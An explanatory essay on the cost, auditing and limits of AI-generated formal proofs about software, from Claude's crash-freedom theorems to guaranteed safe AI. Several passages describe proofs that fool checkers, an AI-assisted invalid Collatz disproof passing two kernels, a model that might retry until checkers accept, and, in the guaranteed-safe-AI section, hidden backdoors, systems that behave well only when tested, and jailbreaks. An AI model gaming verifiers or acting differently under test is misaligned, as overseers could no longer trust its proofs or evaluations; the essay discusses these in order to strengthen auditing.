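The Fermat proof came from an internal model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. At Fable's price, six billion output tokens would cost $300,000. If cache reads made up more than half of the bill, the total would exceed $600,000. These are customer prices, and Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower. At Opus 5.5's price, 350 million output tokens for one library proof would cost $7,000, plus cache reads.

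### A better model

According to accounts of the project, Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 to finish half of a set of 36 proof tasks. The halfway point is a sensible measure because some tasks remain unfinished and so have no total to include in an average. For example, if Opus 5 needed a budget of 10 million tokens per task to finish 18 tasks, Opus 5.5 would need about 6 million.

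The cost saving should be larger, because Anthropic also lowered its prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Franzen, 2026) reports price cuts of 20% for output and 60% for cache reads. With 40% fewer tokens of both kinds, the hypothetical task would cost $36 instead of $125, which is 71% less.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also mentions a saving of 40%, but this is the total cost of typical work compared with Opus 5. The lower prices could account for all of it. If half of a bill consists of cache reads, the price cuts alone reduce it by

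½ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 40%

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) points out that this saving applies at the default effort setting and that the new model costs more than the old one at maximum effort. Agents working on hard proofs may well need more than the default.

The 36 tasks are better evidence about proofs than typical work is, but they do not show how much Opus 5.5 saves on the harder half. That half matters a lot here because a single missing lemma leaves a theorem unproved, so the hardest function in a library can determine the cost of the whole library.

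### Sharing the work

Agents can also save tokens by using each other's results, by 17% according to the same accounts. In their example, the binaries of libcups (printing), freerdp (remote desktops) and libzmq (messaging) share runtime code. An agent that has proved the memory allocator correct for one of these libraries can pass the theorem to agents working on the others.

A simple model shows why the saving is modest. Suppose n libraries each spend a share s of their tokens on code that all of them contain. Proving this code once instead of n times saves

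s × (1 − 1/n)

With three libraries and a share of 25%, this is 25% × ⅔, or about 17%. With 100 libraries it would be just under 25%, which is the limit because the other 75% of the work concerns code that only one library contains.

Sharing theorems also takes work. The linker may place the same allocator at different addresses in different binaries, so a reusable theorem must hold at any address. An agent must also find the theorem and recognise that it fits. In the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of how theorems depend on each other and a plain-language description of each one. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next and searched the descriptions for results they could reuse. The failed attempts contributed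 about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

### OpenSSL at $14 a package

Theorem has estimated the cost of extending the proofs to the packages of Nix, a software build and installation system with one of the largest collections of open-source programs. Many programs use the same few libraries, so the order of work matters a lot. Theorem estimates that two thirds of the machine code in the collection depends on just 9 MB of shared libraries.

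At four bytes per instruction, 9 MB is a little over two million instructions. If the binary that OpenNET mentions is typical, the 239 tests already contain about 4.3 million, although many of these are repeats. So the amount of code isn't prohibitive. But a proof about the 9 MB would rule out crashes only inside the shared libraries. Most of the code that depends on them would remain unproved, so a program that uses them could still crash in its own code.

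For OpenSSL, Theorem puts the cost at about $220,000. Nearly 16,000 packages depend on it, and

$220,000 / 16,000 = $13.75

which agrees with Theorem's figure of about $14 per package. The total is plausible too. At the price of Opus 5.5, $220,000 buys 11 billion output tokens, or 5.5 billion if half of the money goes on cache reads. Theorem therefore expects a proof about OpenSSL to take roughly as much writing as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, the 20 person-years that went into seL4 would come to $4 million, for a far smaller program, though seL4's developers proved a stronger property.

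Bugs in OpenSSL are also expensive. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug, a missing length check, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, and website owners had to replace their secret keys. AddressSanitizer can catch this kind of read, so a crash-freedom proof would have ruled out the bug if the test had called the faulty code. $220,000 is small compared with the damage from another Heartbleed.

But none of the 16,000 projects would pay $220,000 on its own for a benefit that goes mostly to the others. The $14 figure is useful to a funder that can pay for all of them, such as a foundation, a government or a large company.

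### One proof for 16,000 packages

The $14 estimate also depends on one proof being valid for every package. Claude's theorems do not yet allow this, because they are about static binaries and Nix packages normally load OpenSSL as a separate file when they start. The estimate therefore assumes progress on dynamic linking.

A theorem about the separate file would have to hold wherever Linux loads it. When one library calls another, it looks up the function's address in a table that the system fills in as the program starts, so the theorem must assume that the table is correct. The theorem also needs a precondition for each public function. For a function that encrypts n bytes, for instance, the caller must supply n bytes of input and enough room for the output.

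Each package would then need a proof that its calls meet these preconditions. A program that passes OpenSSL a 50-byte buffer but gives its length as 100 bytes can make OpenSSL read past the end of the buffer, even though OpenSSL has no bug. The cost per package is therefore $14 plus the cost of checking its calls, which could easily exceed $14.

OpenSSL's existing fuzz tests do not make this much easier, because they call its functions in fixed ways and miss some code entirely. Lim and colleagues object that a proof about one sequence of calls may not hold for another. That objection is much more serious for a library with 16,000 users than for a single test.

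### Doubling every two months

Theorem estimates that covering 95% of the Nix collection by the end of 2027 would cost $134 million, about 609 times the $220,000 cost of the OpenSSL proof. Theorem assumes that proving speed will keep doubling every two months.

The evidence for this rate consists of seven models released between May and September 2026. At one doubling every two months, those four months contain two doublings, a factor of 4. From late October 2026 to the end of 2027 there are about 14 months, or seven doublings, and

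2<sup>7</sup> = 128

At that rate, the 11-day Fermat proof would take about two hours by the end of 2027.

Seven models are enough to show that proving is getting faster, but not to measure the rate precisely. The forecast covers a period 3.5 times as long as the data does, so any error in the measured number of doublings grows by the same factor. If the true number from May to September was between 1.5 and 2.5, the number over the next 14 months would be between 5.25 and 8.75, and the speed would grow by a factor of between 38 and 430.

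To see how much this matters for the budget, suppose that Theorem spends the money evenly over the 14 months and that the work each dollar buys grows in line with proving speed. If the speed doubles every T months, the total amount of work, measured in months of work at the October 2026 speed, is

(T / ln 2) × (2<sup>14/T</sup> − 1)

For T = 2, this is 366 months, compared with 14 if the speed stays the same. The table shows what the same money would pay for at slower rates.

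| Speed doubles every | Speed at the end of 2027 | Work done, compared with a two-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times | 100% |
| 3 months | 25 times | 29% |
| 4 months | 11 times | 16% |
| Never | No change | 4% |

Even if the two-month rate holds, half the work takes place in November and December 2027, with models that don't exist yet. If the best models were two months late, the project would be about half finished at the deadline.

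The calculation also treats speed and cost as the same thing, but running twice as many agents can halve the time and leave the bill unchanged. Proofs get cheaper only if the model uses fewer tokens or its developer lowers the price per token. Both happened with Opus 5.5, but Anthropic can't cut the price of cache reads by 60% every few months forever.

A steep forecast could still be right. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians expected it to take years, but two years later Claude's agents did it in 11 days. Models can also improve in ways that a token count doesn't measure, such as by writing better tools.

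If Theorem is right about how fast the cost is falling, a proof that costs $220,000 today would cost $110,000 in two months and about $1,700 at the end of 2027. A funder who cares only about the price would wait, but OpenSSL's users would then have to do without the proof for another year. It would make sense to start with the libraries where a bug does the most damage and leave the rest until proofs are cheaper.

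### Costs that don't halve

Some costs, such as having people review specifications, don't fall when models improve. Reading the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues would cost $13,000 if a reviewer read 200 lines an hour and was paid $100 an hour. That would be about 6% of the total if the tokens cost $220,000, but almost 90% if they cost $1,700.

One review of the processor model can serve many libraries, but only someone who knows OpenSSL can review the preconditions for its public functions, and the number of such people won't double every two months.

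Checking proofs takes processor time, which also doesn't fall just because models improve, but this need not be a serious obstacle. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker accepted all 175,187 modules of that proof in under 28 minutes. Proofs about binaries may be slower to check.

Covering threads could make the proof more expensive. Two threads that each execute ten instructions can interleave them in 184,756 different orders, and a server runs many threads for months. A proof covers all the orders at once by using invariants about the shared data that must hold whenever any thread can see it, and these are harder to find than invariants for a single loop. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof about xv6 has 5.5 times as many lines per instruction as OpenNET's example. If covering threads made the OpenSSL proof 5.5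 times as expensive, it would cost $1.2 million, or $76 per package. That estimate is probably too high, because threads are only one reason the xv6 proof is so long.

The choice of processor also adds to the cost. If Theorem extrapolated its estimate from the RISC-V proofs, it may have underestimated the cost of proofs about the x86 files people actually run.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

When the developers change the code, someone has to adapt the proof, a task called proof repair. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) includes it among the ideas that designers of languages for verified software should know. For OpenSSL, proof repair would be permanent work, because its developers publish a new version every April and October and fix security bugs in several older versions in between.

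Suppose ten releases a year need a proof, and each repair costs a fifth of the original proof. The upkeep is then

10 × $44,000 = $440,000 a year

or twice the cost of the first proof. If costs really halve every two months, the upkeep soon becomes negligible. If they stop falling, it becomes the main cost of the whole project.

A fifth is a guess, and the real share depends on how Claude structures the proof. If each lemma holds at any address, only the changed function and perhaps its callers need new reasoning, while a proof full of fixed addresses would need changes almost everywhere. Claude's tools should help, because they can regenerate the routine lemmas for the new binary using few tokens.

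Nix makes the problem more frequent because it rebuilds a package whenever anything used to build it changes, including the compiler and the C library. A small change to the compiler can therefore lead to new builds of almost the entire collection. Many of the new files contain the same instructions as before, and their proofs could carry over after an automatic comparison. But a new compiler version may also arrange a function's instructions differently when its source hasn't changed, and then Claude has to repair the proof.

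The proofs also make work for the developers, because a maintainer has to read each of Claude's patches while thousands of earlier reports are still waiting. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier separate from missing tools and high costs, and expects organisational inertia to persist for some time even as AI makes proofs cheaper. If OpenSSL's maintainers rejected a necessary patch, Nix could apply it to its own packages, but it would then have to maintain its own version of OpenSSL and adapt the patch to every new release.

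## The published proofs: what an outsider can check

A foundation that pays for a proof will want to check it without trusting the people and models that produced it. The first public release reportedly covers 60 of the 239 entry points, from 25 of the 123 libraries. For the other 179 theorems, outsiders still have to trust Anthropic and Theorem.

Each released theorem must come with its binary and the models of RISC-V and Linux, because the statement refers to them and Rocq can't check the proof without them. A reader also needs the source code of Claude's patches, although Rocq can check the proof without it. OpenNET links to a public technical report that describes the method.

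Unrepaired bugs are probably the main reason for holding back the rest. A theorem about a patched library contains the patched binary, which an attacker can compare with the current version to find the bug. This would be a good reason to wait until the maintainers have released a fix. But it would also mean that the release leaves out theorems that especially need an outside check, since Claude changed the programs they describe.

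DeepMind did not have this problem because its agents found no new bugs in Signal, and Chaudhuri and colleagues published their Lean development with their results. Leip's team has put its x86 proof on GitHub. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of Claude's proofs yet.

### An audit, step by step

Mathematicians face the same task. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-written Lean code is useful evidence only after some tests, which nobody has yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers. An audit of Claude's Rocq proofs would have five steps.

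| Step | What a machine does | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the binary | Compiles the source and compares the bytes | Reading the patches |
| Run the checker | Checks every step of the proof | Almost nothing |
| List the axioms | Prints the list | Judging each axiom |
| Examine the statement | Confirms that the proof is of exactly this statement | Deciding whether it means what it should |
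| Examine the models | Runs programs in them and compares the results | Reading the rules, especially those for Linux |

To rebuild cJSON's binary, the auditor applies the patch, if there is one, to the library's source and compiles the fuzz test with the same compiler version and settings. If the result matches the binary in the theorem byte for byte, the theorem is about that source. A mismatch may be harmless, because compilers often record dates or folder names in their output, but someone has to check whether the differences matter. The auditor can also run old fuzzing inputs through the library before and after the patch. If the patched version reaches far less of the code, the patch may have disabled part of the parser.

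The auditor should then discard any compiled proof files and have Rocq recheck everything from the source. The auditor should run this check in a sandbox, because a proof script can run other commands. If checking all 239 proofs takes three weeks of processor time, checking the 60 released ones takes about five days, or about four hours on 32 cores.

Rerunning the checker catches only some kinds of cheating. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is honest, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. One of the dishonest proofs bypasses the kernel, and rechecking exposes it. Listing the axioms exposes two more. The other three pass every automatic check because they change what the symbols or types in the statement mean, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice.

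An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. If a proof is genuine, Rocq's list of its axioms should be short. A typical harmless entry is that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every argument. An entry such as "sprintf always ends normally" would mean that Claude had assumed part of what it was supposed to prove.

Assumptions can also be in the statement itself, where this list doesn't show them. The Ethereum Foundation has published an audit that covers both kinds of assumption in Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a computer ran a RISC-V program correctly. The auditors started with the developers' announcement, then worked through the code from the axioms up, recording what it assumes and what it proves. The developers had already acknowledged several unusual assumptions in the announcement, including that memory behaves consistently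 and that certain lookup tables are correct. Someone who read only a headline about the proofs would be unlikely to guess these.

### Reading the statement

The auditor can write the general statement of crash freedom independently and use Rocq to confirm that each of Claude's theorems proves exactly this statement for its binary. For Lean, a tool called comparator does this, and Keles thinks it is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs.

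The definitions used in the theorem's statement need the most attention. On Linux, AddressSanitizer normally stops a faulty program by making it exit with an error code. If the definition of a normal ending included exits with any code, a program that overran its buffers on every input could satisfy the theorem.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how small such a mistake can be. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. Karazoupis deliberately replaced the equation p + q = n with a condition that amounts to

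(p + q) − n = 0

The two are equivalent for ordinary integers but not for Lean's natural numbers, which can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upwards. Six checkers accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the right sum only for 6.

A condition that nothing satisfies is just as damaging. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example in which researchers gave a language model a false piece of algebra to formalise:

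if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51

The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the false claim became provable. A machine model that allowed no runs would make a crash-freedom theorem true in the same way.

An auditor could test the definitions and the models together with little effort. The public reports of bugs that Claude found include or describe inputs that crash the unpatched program. The auditor could take an unpatched binary and its crashing input and follow the run in the machine model. The model must allow that run, and the definition must count its ending as a failure. If either check fails, something in the trusted base is wrong, and the auditor has found this out without reading all of it. DeepMind did something similar by reintroducing two old bugs into Signal.

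Tests like this can't replace reading. The auditor can run the official test programs for the RISC-V instructions in the model, but the rules for Linux are harder to test because Linux may respond to the same request in several ways, and a test shows only one of them. A person has to check, for example, whether the model ever lets a request for memory fail. Keles thinks the trusted surface is still huge, even for proofs about binaries.

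### How a false proof can get past a checker

In August 2026 someone got an invalid proof past a checker, apparently by accident. Kleppmann had described sneaking one past a checker as virtually impossible in December 2025.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

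A kernel has to check that every expression has the right type, for instance that a number appears where one is required. For certain nested definitions, Lean's kernel checked a simplified copy instead of the original. If the definition had an unused parameter, the copy omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression that the proof supplied for that parameter. An expression of the wrong type there was enough to derive a contradiction.

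One contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose both A and not-A have proofs, and let Q be any statement, such as "the Collatz conjecture is false" or "cJSON never crashes". Since A holds, "A or Q" holds. Since not-A also holds, Q must hold.

Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

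A second checker should help, since it is unlikely to contain the same mistake. If each checker accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. Nanoda did examine the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let it through. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. The one-in-a-million calculation doesn't apply to a model that tries many proofs until both checkers accept one.

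The current version of nanoda no longer had the bug, so a second checker is still worth using and keeping up to date. An AI model specialised in cybersecurity later helped to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. lean4lean's developers had copied this part of the official kernel's design, and their checker had the same bug, so a second checker is most useful when its developers have worked independently.

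Software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. The bug made a bogus proof of a few lines appear with the marks Lean gives to correct proofs. The kernel's logic was not at fault. An auditor should therefore rely on a separate run of the checker rather than on what an editor displays.

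*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable. It doesn't cover bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime, where kirancodes.me reported an overflow in April. Because Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, Lean's developers also had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method.

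These checkers are for Lean, and Claude's theorems are in Rocq. Rocq has had bugs of this kind too, and its developers keep a public list of them. Rocq comes with a separate program for rechecking compiled proofs, but that program shares much of the kernel's code and probably many of its bugs. An independent checker for the 239 theorems would therefore be valuable.

The length of the proofs need not prevent outsiders from checking them. Claude's 180 million lines consist of 239 separate proofs of about 750,000 lines each. De Moura warns that external checkers can't yet cope with the largest Lean developments, but one of those has over 50 million lines. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. This comparison is encouraging but rough, because a line about machine code may take much longer to check than a line of mathematics.

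A flaw in Rocq's kernel is probably not the most likely reason for one of Claude's theorems to be wrong. The Collatz disproof had to send its definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean people normally use would have rejected it. Ordinary proofs about registers and memory don't need to do this. But an agent stuck on a lemma for days may try unusual methods, so it would make sense to search the proofs for commands that bypass the usual route.

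### Why "verified software" is misleading

Outsiders can test the trusted base with little effort by fuzzing the proved binaries. If an input under 64 MB crashes a published binary on a RISC-V machine within the theorem's assumptions, something in the trusted base is wrong. A false theorem is easy to refute this way because it makes a claim about all inputs, so one counterexample is enough. Keles argues, correctly, that the same asymmetry makes a bug report easier to trust than a proof, since anyone can try the input in the report, while a single mistake in a definition, a model or the checker can invalidate the proof.

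He also thinks people used to excuse vague claims that software was verified because they could rely on the researchers' reputations. Nobody expected experts to spend years proving something trivial about seL4 or CompCert. Other researchers reviewed both projects extensively and built on them, and both still had bugs. An agent has no reputation to lose, and Keles guesses that because of AI there is now perhaps a thousand times as much "formally verified" software, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants every announcement to list what was proved and what was assumed, and credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with doing so.

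A dispute from early 2026 shows why the wording matters. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. By this account, Cryspen closed the proposed fixes, accused Symbolic Software of bad faith, and a week later published a long reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account may be one-sided. If a library comes with a list of its functions and the property proved for each, a reader can check whether a bug contradicts a theorem or is in code that no theorem covers.

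Tolmach and Klaus see the choice of specifications and models as the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells help with this choice, but the evidence they cite comes from other people's studies. In one, the specifications that leading AI models wrote for real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. In another, 89.5% of an agent's formal mathematical statements passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements had the intended meaning.

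Claude's crash-freedom theorems largely avoid this problem. Tolmach and Klaus want the connection between the code and its formal model to be mechanical, and here it is, because no language model has to interpret the C code. Their objection applies much more strongly to the Python interpreter, whose specification a language model probably wrote.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which Gavran revisited in August 2026. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used it in their own work, and that they tend to find mistakes as they do this. Proofs about programs, they said, are long and dull, so nobody would do this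 for them, and people would never believe them in the same way.

The authors also thought that hardly any theorem would ever have a complete formal proof. That now looks wrong, given the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But they were right that people don't read proofs about programs. An average proof by Claude would take 250 hours to read, at 50 lines to a page and a minute a page.

Readers find mistakes in a proof's reasoning, but a proof checker does this better than any person could in a proof of more than 10,000 pages. Readers also judge whether the statement is worth proving, which a checker can't do. Using a theorem elsewhere partly replaces this judgment. For example, if several agents rely on one theorem about the memory allocator, they will soon notice a precondition that no caller can meet. Readers of mathematics also gain understanding, which is lost when nobody reads the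 proof, but few people would want to understand 18,000 instructions.

The checker still goes through the kind of social process that the 1979 paper describes. Kumar published a surprising result, other people doubted it, and within three days one of them had found the mistake. Every Rocq user also adds a little to the case for trusting its kernel. Claude's 60 published theorems have had much less of this scrutiny. To check them, an outsider would have to read one general statement, two models, some patches and 60 short tests. The work is manageable but rather dull, and nobody seems to have reported doing it yet.

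## From verified software to proofs about AI systems

Some people who hope that proofs will make AI safer want to prove properties of the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the operating system, the cryptography and the servers that store its weights (the billions of numbers the model learns in training). Others want to prove that the AI system itself will behave safely. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries directly support the first goal but do much less for the second, because no fuzz test defines what a safe action is.

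### The software around the model

Anyone who copies the weights of a strong model can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to protect weights even from the most capable state attackers. Each would have separate zones connected by formally verified protocols and data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction). Every component would be minimal, and operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software that doesn't change.

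These restrictions inconvenience operators but make proofs easier, since small programs need shorter proofs and unchanging programs need no proof repair. Donaldson (2026), of Imperial College London, recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that re-verifying seL4 after its developers added a single feature took about a person-year. He worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, which he found much less principled but far better at finding bugs in large systems. He now thinks AI may finally let formal methods scale.

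The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has forecast verified compilers, kernels and chips. CompCert, seL4 and Centaur's processor designs, respectively, are early examples. It is not yet known whether proofs can cover the much larger products that data centres use, but the results on the 123 libraries are encouraging. The libraries include code that servers need for reading files and handling web requests, and Claude proved theorems about this code without the developers having to prepare it.

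However, protecting weights also requires a theorem about secrecy, like those about Signal, because a server could satisfy a crash-freedom theorem and still send its weights to anyone who asked. A thief who has an employee's password could also steal the weights, whatever has been proved about the software.

AI servers also do most of their work on GPUs, which run thousands of threads at once, while Claude's theorems cover a single thread. A typical GPU bug is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Donaldson spent years on GPUVerify, a tool that tries to prove automatically that GPU programs have no data races. He attempted only this property because proving more would have been harder to automate.

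### A server that computes the right token

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for customers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds it. Many businesses and public services now depend on this software, so great damage could result from an attack that shuts it down or a bug that mixes up the data of customers who share a GPU.

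Donaldson points out that this software has an unusually clean specification. A language model calculates scores for every possible next token from its weights and the tokens so far. In simplified notation, a server S is correct if

for every request x: S(x) = Model(weights, x)

The proof is difficult because a fast server doesn't calculate Model in the obvious way. If two requests start with the same text, the server can store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. It also processes many customers' requests together and lets new ones join the batch as others finish. The proof must show that these optimizations don't change the answers.

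Such a theorem would also rule out leaks in which one customer's text affects another's answer, because the right-hand side of the equation includes no other customer's request. If the server looked up the wrong stored results and answered one customer using another's documents, the equation would be false. But the theorem would not cover leaks through timing. A cached prompt gets a faster answer, so someone who measures response times may be able to tell that another customer recently sent the same text.

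Rounding makes the specification a little less clean. Computers round the results of most arithmetic with fractions, so the order of additions can matter. With ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers,

(10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> = 0

(10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer can't store 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 exactly and rounds it to 10<sup>16</sup>. Batching can change the order of additions, so the specification has to allow small differences in the scores. If the two highest scores differ by less than the permitted amount, the specification must accept either token.

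This is still a far more exact specification than most large programs have. But the theorem would be the same whether Model is a harmless assistant or one that helps its users build weapons, so a verified server would run either one exactly as specified.

### What "guaranteed safe" means

The best-known programme for the second hope is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

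The strongest form of guarantee resembles the crash-freedom theorem. For an AI system A, one could write

for every situation s and every future f in Futures(A, s): Safe(f)

Futures replaces Runs, the set of runs that the machine model allows, and Safe replaces Normal. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the probability of an unsafe future is at most some small number ε. They want society to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation.

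Their case for proofs starts from the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that testers can't find without knowing the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Even without deception, testing provides little evidence about rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. One can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but with 95% confidence only that it fails less than three times per million miles. Even this assumes that road conditions don't change. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the test results may no longer apply.

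The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A robot that always stops

A hypothetical warehouse robot shows what the three components might look like. The robot moves at 2 metres a second, needs half a second to react, and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The specification is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second.

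The robot travels 1 metre while it reacts and another metre while it brakes, which takes a second. During those 1.5 seconds a person can come up to 3 metres closer. So if the robot always starts to brake when someone is 5 metres away, it will have stopped before they touch:

1 + 1 + 3 = 5

This proof holds however clever or badly trained the robot's steering software is, provided that a simple verified program controls the brakes. The world model allows for people moving in any direction, so it doesn't need to predict where they will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, in which the model includes more futures than can happen.

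Someone running at 6 metres a second, however, covers 9 metres in 1.5 seconds, so allowing for runners raises the safe distance to 11 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly ever move. The model also assumes that the floor is dry, that the sensors work and that nobody comes down a ladder into the robot's path. The specification treats only one kind of event as harm, so a robot that stops in front of a fire exit still satisfies the theorem.

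For a robot with a single task, engineers can extend the list of assumptions and harms until it seems adequate. A general assistant that writes software, advises on medicines and negotiates contracts would need a world model that includes biology, markets and human psychology. Its harms may also appear years later and have many causes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them, and note that harm is sometimes easier to define for a particular use.

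Crash freedom has neither problem. Engineers design RISC-V processors to follow a written definition of every instruction, so the machine model has an exact definition to match, and anyone can compare the model with a real chip. People were not designed to follow such a definition. Everyone can also agree on whether a program ended normally, but people disagree about whether an action was harmful even when they know everything that happened.

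A simple inequality shows why the world model matters so much. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm when the world model is right, and δ the probability that it leaves out something important. Then all one can conclude about the real world is

Pr(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the guarantee only limits the risk of failure to about 1%. Better proofs reduce ε but not δ, which depends on knowledge of the world. δ may grow over time because powerful AI is likely to create situations that nobody has seen before, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

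### Objections and replies

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, compares guaranteed safe AI with the calculations structural engineers make for bridges and buildings. It finds some similarities but argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond such methods, because its supporters hope to derive very strong proofs from a formal safety specification. Engineers calculate how much load a bridge can bear and add a margin, but nobody asks them to prove that the bridge will never contribute to anyone's harm.

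Sceptics also argue that models of the physical world are rough and hold only for short periods. Supporters answer that bridges designed with rough models stand for a very long time. They add that anyone can check a proof that a design follows the rules, so people don't have to rely on the opinion of an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. This is a good argument for proofs about design rules. But bridge engineers learned which rules matter from many collapses, and a rule about AI would have to be right before the disaster it is meant to prevent.

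Adversaries further weaken the comparison with bridges. A model of a steel beam assumes normal steel, and a saboteur at the steelworks can make that assumption false. Supporters of formal methods accept this and want the models to include such sabotage. But each addition makes the model larger, and a more intelligent adversary may find a weakness the modellers didn't think of.

In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a supporter of formal verification expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and warns that the transition to provably safe technology may involve great hardship and loss of life. The supporter argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards.

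That is also the best answer to an objection based on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. But a developer only needs a proof about one program, and can rewrite the program if they can't find one. Claude proved that 239 test programs always stop. Some safe programs have no manageable proof, and the supporter advises against building those.

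Other sceptics doubted that AI would help prove correctness before superintelligence arrived. For software, this already looks wrong, because Claude and DeepMind's agents did so much of the proof work in 2026. The doubts about world models and specifications are as strong as before, because making proofs easier to find doesn't reduce the number of things a world model can leave out or the disagreement about what counts as harm.

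### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Even if both problems were solved for a particular task, with a complete world model and an exact specification, someone would still have to prove something about the neural network, which has no loops or functions whose purpose a programmer could explain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how hard this is under nearly ideal conditions in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later took part in the October 2026 work with Anthropic.

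They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Given 49, 10, 50 and 3, for example, the right answer is 50. The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models, but have only one layer. The theorem for each network N is a lower limit b on its accuracy:

the share of all sequences that N answers correctly ≥ b

No world model is necessary because the inputs are all sequences of four numbers, and the specification is just the definition of "largest".

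The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) sequences and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. It becomes impossible for longer sequences, so the team chose sequences of four numbers.

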